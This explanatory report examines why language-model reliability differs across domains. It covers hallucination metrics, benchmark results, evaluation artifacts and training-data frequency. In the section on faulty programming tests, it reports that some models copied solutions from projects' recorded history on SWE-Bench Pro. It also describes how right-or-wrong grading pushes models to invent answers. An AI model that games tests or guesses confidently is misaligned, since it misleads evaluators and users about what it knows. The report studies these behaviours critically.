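# Why language model reliability differs so much from one domain to another

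## What reliability means and how large the gaps between domains are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People use models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to answer questions, write software and draft professional documents. The quality of their answers depends heavily on the *domain*, which is a subject or kind of work with similar questions, such as law, programming or medicine.

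An exam from October 2026 illustrates how uneven reliability can be. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran the leading ones on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%. The models had no search engine or other aid, so they had to recall the facts. Some of the gap may simply reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Still, both models can solve research problems in mathematics, and Astra missed half of the knowledge questions.

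### Accuracy, abstention and the rest

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Most tests report only this figure, which leaves out what the model does with the remaining questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, one model replies "I don't know" and the other makes something up. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but anyone relying on the second model has to check all 100 answers, since the invented ones look just like the correct ones.

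Declining to answer is *abstention*. A false statement presented as fact is a *hallucination*. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In the example it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. The rate excludes correct answers, so a model that gets 99 questions right and answers the last one wrongly also has a hallucination rate of 100%. Some researchers instead count false statements as a share of everything the model wrote, which gives quite different numbers for the same behaviour.

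*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of 50 answers, about 40 of them are correct. A model needs calibration to abstain usefully, because it can only decline the right questions if its confidence is lower on the ones it would get wrong.

Reliability also includes *consistency*, meaning that repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit evaluator METR tracks how long a task AI models can manage. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was close to 50%, but that average describes only the last group well. In the first two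 groups, a user who knew which group a task belonged to could predict the result.

*Reliability* is how far a user can depend on a model's answers. It includes how accurate and consistent the answers are, and whether the model declines to answer when it does not know.

### Where a model's answers come from

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers use a very large body of text to adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text. Training rewards accurate prediction whether the text is true or false. The model learns whatever improves its predictions, including grammar, the usual steps of a calculation, and the capital of France. It has no separate table of facts to consult, so it can recall a date or the name of a court case only if training left enough of a trace in the parameters.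 It can produce a fluent sentence with or without that trace, which is why it can cite a plausible article that doesn't exist.

*Post-training* covers the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For an essay or a piece of advice, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences. For some tasks, developers have an *automatic checker*, a program that determines whether an answer is right without human judgement, for example by running software tests, comparing the answer with an answer key or checking a proof. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the checker's result as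 the reward. Post-training also affects how readily a model abstains.

Many systems also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A search can supply facts that the model's parameters lack. Running code produces *executable feedback*, such as an error message or a failed test, which the model can use to correct its answer before giving it. Evaluating a model with tools therefore measures something different from evaluating it without them, even on the same questions.

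### Measuring recall in six domains

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure recall and abstention together. The benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs, launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team kept those that were hard for current models. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. Another asks which version of NumPy, a programming library, first allowed a particular function to accept an empty list.

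Models get no tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that testing recall alone is still worthwhile when most products can search the web, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, it has to recognise an acronym before it can look for the right thing.

A second model grades each reply. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, the reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the number of replies in these four groups, the three measures are:

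- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels one right answer. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, so each failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 64% of those questions. That is about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, the same as its number of right answers, so its index comes out at roughly zero. GPT-5's rate was 81%, which gives about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and an index near −10.

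The table compares these two with two Claude models from the same launch. The shares of wrong answers, the hallucination rate of Claude 4.1 Opus and the three approximate index values were calculated from the formulas and rounded figures that Jackson and colleagues published.

| Model (November 2025) | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
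| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus came first out of 36 models, although its accuracy was slightly lower than that of Grok 4 or GPT-5. More surprisingly, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, beat GPT-5 with less than half its accuracy. Whether this ranking makes sense depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues mention halving the penalty for a wrong answer as an option. On the figures above, GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5, reversing their order. Under the full penalty, a model that declined every question would score zero and take fourth place, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

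Scores have risen a great deal since. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the ranking on the 6,000-question version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 33. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Only part of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, even though it was no more accurate (55% against 56%), because it gave far fewer wrong answers, around 22 per 100 questions instead of 40.

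In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy or that the company had already made public. Its scores are not directly comparable with the older ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking, which predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, which together with its index implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's index and 11% hallucination rate imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gives about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about seventeen more wrong ones.

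### Differences between the six domains

No model led in every domain at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 did best in business; and Grok 4 did best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Because the order of models changes from domain to domain, reliability must depend on how each developer builds its models as well as on the subject.

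Artificial Analysis presents its results by domain as a colour chart and rescales the scores within each domain, so that green marks the best model and red the worst. Green can therefore stand for very different scores in different domains, and the chart does not show whether law is harder for models than health.

In this benchmark, "software engineering" covers facts about software, such as the NumPy version above, and a model that writes excellent programs may still misremember a version number. Part of the apparent gap between domains therefore comes from differences in the kinds of questions asked, which also produced the HLE-Diamond result.

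One way around this is to hold the task fixed and vary only the field. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) does this for academic references, measuring the hallucination rate as the share of references the models invented. The rate was 26.6% in research on language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Hallucination was more strongly associated with the field than with the framing of the request (0.193 against 0.115, where 0 means no association and 1 means complete association). Both associations are modest, so the field alone is a poor guide to whether a given reference is real.

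### How long a task a model can manage

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare because the tests differ in difficulty. METR therefore uses human working time as a common scale. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which is usually much less.

METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks. In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the idea to other kinds of work. METR ran no new experiments on models for the main comparison. It took nine existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate the human time per task, collected the published scores of leading models, and fitted a curve:

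odds of failure = exp(β × log₂(t / h))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how steeply failure rises with task length. When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success. For multiple-choice tests, METR added a correction for lucky guesses. If a benchmark published separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate both h and β from them. When there was only an overall score, as was often the case, METR set β to about 0.6, its average on the original software tasks, and found the h that would reproduce the score. With that β, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 35% of 200-minute tasks. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave estimates within a factor of two of those from the full method.

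Graduate-level science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks had similar horizons, of 50 to 200 minutes or somewhat more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, which means operating a desktop or a website much as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Compared with a horizon of 100 minutes, that is one to two and a half minutes.

It is unclear how much of this gap reflects differences in reasoning. Inaccurate mouse clicks were behind 75% of failures on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, according to its developers. METR notes, however, that inaccurate clicking may not explain the equally poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, which gives models the underlying structure of a web page. The estimates are also quite noisy, since many benchmarks had no measured human times and METR had to infer them. METR left video understanding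 out of the main comparison because the length of a video barely predicted whether models would fail. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are barely represented in these tests.

The figures describe the models of early 2025. Horizons were doubling so quickly that the absolute values are now long out of date, and METR has published newer ones only for software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026 it added a warning that its tasks in these domains cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For other domains it still refers to the 2025 comparison. The ratio between domains may have changed less than the absolute horizons, because computer use was improving at about the same pace as software, roughly two years behind. Nobody has confirmed this with current models.

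### Jagged profiles

People often call such an uneven set of abilities "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which found that the line between office tasks AI could and could not automate did not match people's perceptions of difficulty. The term is still in use. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the business professor Ethan Mollick's description of Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

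Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure this unevenness. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. This measures how far the model is above or below the average person, relative to how much people differ from each other. They cap each value at plus or minus 3 so that one superhuman result does not outweigh the others. These values make up the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its *jaggedness index*. A model scores 0 if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

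The worked example has two tasks. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the human average is 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, or 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% and the model scored 41%, or 1.02 standard deviations below the average. The index is 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages, which lowers the index to 0.91. It is better at both tasks, and its performance is more even because it gained more on the puzzles.

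Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and the result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline consists of experts. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would very probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its index would rise from 1.5 to 2.0. The index also relies on task scores that treat a confident wrong answer the same as "I don't know", which is a serious omission for questions about reliability.

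### The top of the range

Model performance has risen most sharply in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. In October 2026, the same model answered half of the knowledge questions on HLE-Diamond.

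Models can also do well on other tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step. But a checkable answer does not guarantee a high score. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 63%, on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model passes only if its work clears every automatic test. The best result in October was 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, which combines tests with a judgement on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Developers of new benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, so these figures do not mean that models are worse at programming than at recalling facts.

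Five explanations could account for gaps of this kind, and several may hold at once:

- The training text may state the facts of some domains far more often, and in more different ways, than those of others, and this *redundancy* may decide which facts a model retains.
- The text may be correct and consistent in one domain and full of errors, contradictions and outdated statements in another.
- In programming and a few other domains, a model can run or test its answer and correct it before anyone relies on it.
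- Where an automatic checker exists, developers can use RLVR to reward correct answers directly, while elsewhere they have to fall back on human preferences or imitation.
- Some of the gap may be an *evaluation artifact*, a difference in scores that comes from how people built or graded a test and not from what the model can do.

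## How much of the gap comes from the tests

Differences in training can explain a gap between domains only if the gap is real. A test can create an apparent gap when models are equally able in both domains, or hide a gap that exists. The direction of an evaluation artifact's effect on a comparison therefore matters as well as its size.

### Which tasks become tests

Benchmark developers have to score many answers for every new model, so they prefer tasks that a program can score. METR points out that automatic scoring also makes a task easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, so models tend to advance fastest on the kind of task that fills benchmarks. People may also build benchmarks where they expect progress soon and leave the slow domains unmeasured. METR expects real work to be harder for models than benchmarks in the same domain, but does not know by how much. Existing benchmarks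 therefore probably understate the spread between domains, because they leave out some of the weakest.

The choice of test problems also makes models look more reliable within a domain than they are, and programming is the best-documented case. SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code at the time, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Epoch AI notes that this grading method favours problems with a clear description and an unambiguous fix, which are unlike much of an engineer's daily work. An experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the 500 problems in under an hour each.

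A project may refuse a change even if it passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the project's official code.) They also reviewed the original human fixes, which let METR measure how strict they were. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the tests. Their projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems, but the direction is clear: programming gets more lenient grades from automatic tests than other domains get from experts who judge the whole answer.

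### Questions chosen to be hard

Developers also discard questions that current models find easy, as Jackson and colleagues did for AA-Omniscience. This makes sense for ranking models, but it can erase differences between domains.

Suppose a model can answer 900 of 1,000 candidate questions in medicine and 600 of 1,000 in law. In each domain, the test's developers keep every question the model misses and add enough of the others to bring its accuracy to 40%. The medical test then has 167 questions, of which the model answers 67, and the law test has 667, of which it answers 267. This filtering hides the 30-point gap between the domains. The developers could instead exaggerate the gap by setting the target accuracy for law more than 30 points below the target for medicine, or reverse it by setting the target for medicine below the one for law.

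The domains of AA-Omniscience also differ in what questions may ask. Questions were not supposed to depend on the wording of a particular source, but Jackson and colleagues made an exception for law, where a question may ask about a specific section of a statute. They also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favor GPT-5 and related models. Outsiders cannot easily check the results by domain because the public sample contains only a tenth of the questions, too few for a reliable score in each domain.

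### Lucky guesses and wrong answer keys

In a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. If it knows a share k of the answers, guesses the rest, and a share e of the answer keys is wrong, its expected score is:

score = k × (1 − e) + (1 − k) / 4

Errors in a test's answer key can lower a model's score even when its answers are right. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test and guesses the rest at random. With a perfect key, it should score 92.5%, including 2.5 points from lucky guesses. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, it should score 83.5%, because nine points' worth of its correct answers no longer match the key. The points from guessing stay the same, since a random guess is equally likely to match a right or wrong key.

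Guessing makes domains look more alike, and so do wrong answer keys when they are equally common in each domain. If a model knows 90% of the answers in one domain and 50% in another, the real gap is 40 points. If it guesses the rest on four-option questions, it scores 92.5% and 62.5%, a gap of 30. With a tenth of the keys wrong in both domains, the gap falls to 26. If only one domain had those wrong keys, a model that knew 90% of the answers in both would score nine points lower there.

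Faulty questions do cluster by subject. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They estimated that about 6.5% of the exam's questions contained an error, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some of the faulty questions were unclearly worded or had several right answers, so the formula above does not apply directly, but a low virology score was still very weak evidence of how much virology a model knew.

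Correcting answer keys can reveal real model failures as well as remove false ones. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from 15 popular benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The best models of the time still got some elementary arithmetic word problems wrong. When people know a test contains errors, they tend to blame the test for a model's last few failures, even though some of them are real mistakes by the model.

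### Faulty tests and leaked solutions in programming

The hidden tests used to grade programming problems can be wrong, just as answer keys can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

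The tests were too strict in 49 problems. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description did not mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

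The 138 audited problems were among the hardest in the set, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to all 500. But the 82 faulty problems already make up 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", still gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that failed these 82 problems and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left the benchmark almost no room to measure further improvement in programming ability.

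Faulty tests make models look worse at programming than they are, while *contamination* makes them look better. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training text. The risk is high in programming because the projects, their discussions and their fixes are public. To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to get three other models to reveal them: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Further models judged how much each one had revealed and checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem's text, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to do so.

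This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points they gained from it. The best clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not require. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Knowing a framework's history helps a programmer, so this is not cheating in any simple sense. But a strict test like this rewards a model for remembering one particular solution and fails a model that works out an equally good one.

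In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Another audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

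If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones would score 70%, so at least ten of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. OpenAI's engineers found that some of these, 9.4% of all tasks, had tests that could let an incomplete solution through. Models may also have gained points by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. These audits leave it unclear whether programming scores are too high or too low overall, but they show that a ten-point difference between a programming benchmark and a test in another domain is too small to interpret.

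### Tools, memory and room to write

A model's score also depends on the software that passes it the task and carries out its actions. The largest recorded effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

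| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. At medium effort, the difference for GPT-6 Astra was even larger, 38.6% against 98.4%, and the lower score cost more than twice as much. The ranking also depends on the set-up. In the standard one, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

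Before the GPT-6 models, ARC-AGI-3 looked like a striking example of uneven ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to forgetting. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, and ARC Prize has a good reason to test every company's model in the same way. But human players remember what they have already tried, so testing with memory is a fairer way to judge whether models are worse at these games than at mathematics, and most of the gap disappears when they are tested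 that way.

A limit on answer length lowers scores in domains that need long calculations. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave models at most 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per answer. Three Qwen models reached the limit before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 attempts at mathematics problems, but in none of 450 attempts at school science questions. An ordinary accuracy score would count all 49 as mistakes in mathematics. Two DeepSeek models reached the limit before giving a final answer in 5 of 300 attempts at the mathematics problems. With four times the limit, they finished all five answers, but only three were correct.

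The instructions given to a model also affect its score. In SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI has to tell models not to change the existing tests, because a model that sensibly renames a function and updates its tests to match would fail the hidden ones. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its software, the test environments and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. METR warns that many public leaderboards mix results from different set-ups. A gap in scores between two domains can therefore come partly from differences in how engineers set up the tests.

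### Models as graders

When an answer can take many forms, developers often ask another model to grade it. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. Overall scores barely changed over ten repetitions, so they had little random variation, but the grading could still be consistently biased.

The grader's instructions are stricter in some domains than in others. If the reference answer is "100 million", a reply of "100.2 million" counts as correct. Version and section numbers have to match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the answer is "1.5.0". Questions about such numbers are common in software and law, so this rule probably lowers scores there compared with business. The instructions also treat approximate figures inconsistently, because "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference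 answer is 28 million. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many grades depend on such rules.

Matching answers by a fixed rule has the opposite weakness of rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In Yang and Hou's study, a matching program put DeepSeek's models 7.9 points behind Qwen's in mathematics. Three model judges then reviewed 164 of the rejected answers and unanimously accepted 118. After this review, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. The reversal is weak evidence of which models are better, because the judges saw 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures under the shorter limit but only 24 of Qwen's 77. It does show that simple matching can badly underrate performance in domains where one answer can be written in several ways, which is not a problem for science questions with lettered options.

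### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The artifacts described so far distort a model's score without changing the model. Grading may also change how models behave. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent answers partly because the most influential tests reward them for it.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to rate replies from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" may still get a lower rating than a reply containing made-up information. Several of the ten use models as graders, which can also mark a confident wrong answer as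 correct. A developer who adjusts a model to do well on such tests will end up with one that guesses.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points, the average gain from answering is:

p − λ × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). AA-Omniscience sets λ at 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Halving the penalty lowers the threshold to one third. To set a threshold t, a test needs a penalty of t / (1 − t), which is 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for 75%, but by their own formula that corresponds to 67%.)

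Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, which harms reliability most in domains where a model knows least. Suppose a model knows 95% of the answers in one domain and 50% in another, and one in ten of its guesses on the remaining questions is right. In the stronger domain, guessing raises accuracy from 95% to 95.5% and adds 4.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. In the weaker one, it raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, so the incentive to guess is ten times as large, and it adds 45 wrong answers where the model could have admitted it didn't know. Guessing therefore makes the two domains look slightly closer in accuracy, even though it adds far more errors in the weaker one.

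The arithmetic is correct, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. The survey of benchmarks shows what developers have an incentive to do, but the paper includes no experiment in which a laboratory changed its grading and hallucinations fell. Guessing also begins earlier, in pretraining, which leaves models prone to errors about facts that appear only once in the text. Recent results on AA-Omniscience do fit the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor without getting more right, which suggests that much of the guessing was avoidable.

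Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, the benchmark can't fairly compare models that often abstain with models that usually answer, because their ranking depends on a penalty missing from the instructions. Stating the threshold also lets an evaluator vary it and see whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises. These changes would still be needed for models that use a search engine, since a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains from guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty.

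### What remains of the gaps

Some of the gaps are too large, or vary too much between models, to be artifacts of the tests. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus scores 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra scores 50%. If the models were really just as good at the knowledge questions and wrong answer keys were hiding it, about 26% of the keys would have to be wrong to produce Opus's score, and about 36% to produce Astra's. The two models answered the same questions, so a single set of keys could hardly explain both scores. A difference in difficulty doesn't readily explain why two models that tie on reasoning are eight points apart on knowledge. With 500 questions in each half, a difference of that size is also unlikely to be chance.

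Invented references were almost twice as common in structural engineering as in AI research. This difference is also hard to dismiss as an effect of the test, because the task was the same in every field and nobody had chosen each field's questions by difficulty.

The gap in computer use is less certain. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use than in software. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about 1.7 to 1 in the standard set-up and about 70 to 1 with the provider's features. In METR's formula, with its usual value of β, an improvement of that size would lengthen a model's time horizon about 75-fold. This is only a rough analogy, because ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games are a different kind of test and their scores are not simple pass rates. Even so, a better set-up could conceivably close most of a gap that looks very large on METR's scale.

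Statistical studies of many models seem at first to count against real differences between domains. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of this pattern. They also found a narrower factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

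A general factor is compatible with large gaps between domains, because it describes differences between models. For example, three models might score 30%, 40% and 50% in law and 60%, 70% and 80% in mathematics. One number per model would predict every score perfectly, yet each model would be 30 points worse in law. The analysis does make it less likely that models have wholly separate abilities for each domain, but it probably overstates how closely those abilities are linked, since almost every score rises with size in a sample that runs from very small models to very large ones. The leading models are much closer together in general ability, so differences in their strengths across domains matter more.

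The tests in these analyses also measure how often models are right, but not whether they abstain when they should. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models recalled more facts but did not consistently hallucinate less. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad index of ability but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranks below the leaders on most general tests, was among the more reliable. A model's general ability therefore predicts its accuracy reasonably well but its hallucination rate poorly.

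## How often a fact is repeated in the training text

How often a fact is repeated in the training text may explain why the two models that tied on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions both did much worse on its knowledge questions. A model can work out the answer to a reasoning question, but it must have learned a name or date from the text.

### Arbitrary facts and learnable rules

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separate *systematic* facts from *arbitrary* ones. One systematic fact is that 572 is less than 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers work can get this right without having seen the two numbers together. An arbitrary fact, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, follows from no rule, so a model that has not read it can only guess. Birthdays and the names of court cases are also arbitrary.

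During pretraining, thousands of different sums push the model's parameters towards the same method of adding, so practice on one sum helps with the next. When a sentence gives an obscure poet's birthday, the text around it doesn't help the model learn the date in this way. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), updates from more common text often overwrite the small change that such a sentence makes to the parameters.

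The difference also appears when researchers trace answers back to the training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers estimated which documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematics problem tended to influence answers to other problems of the same type, but this was not true of factual questions. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, but to almost none of the reasoning questions, even when those answers appeared elsewhere in the training text they examined.

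### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to measure how recall depends on the training text. For a question such as "In which city was the poet Dante born?", they used a program that recognises people, places and other named things to count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough because not every matching document contains the answer. When the team read one for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

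Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. Counting documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, did not predict accuracy for rare pairs, so accuracy depends on how often the text connects the two.

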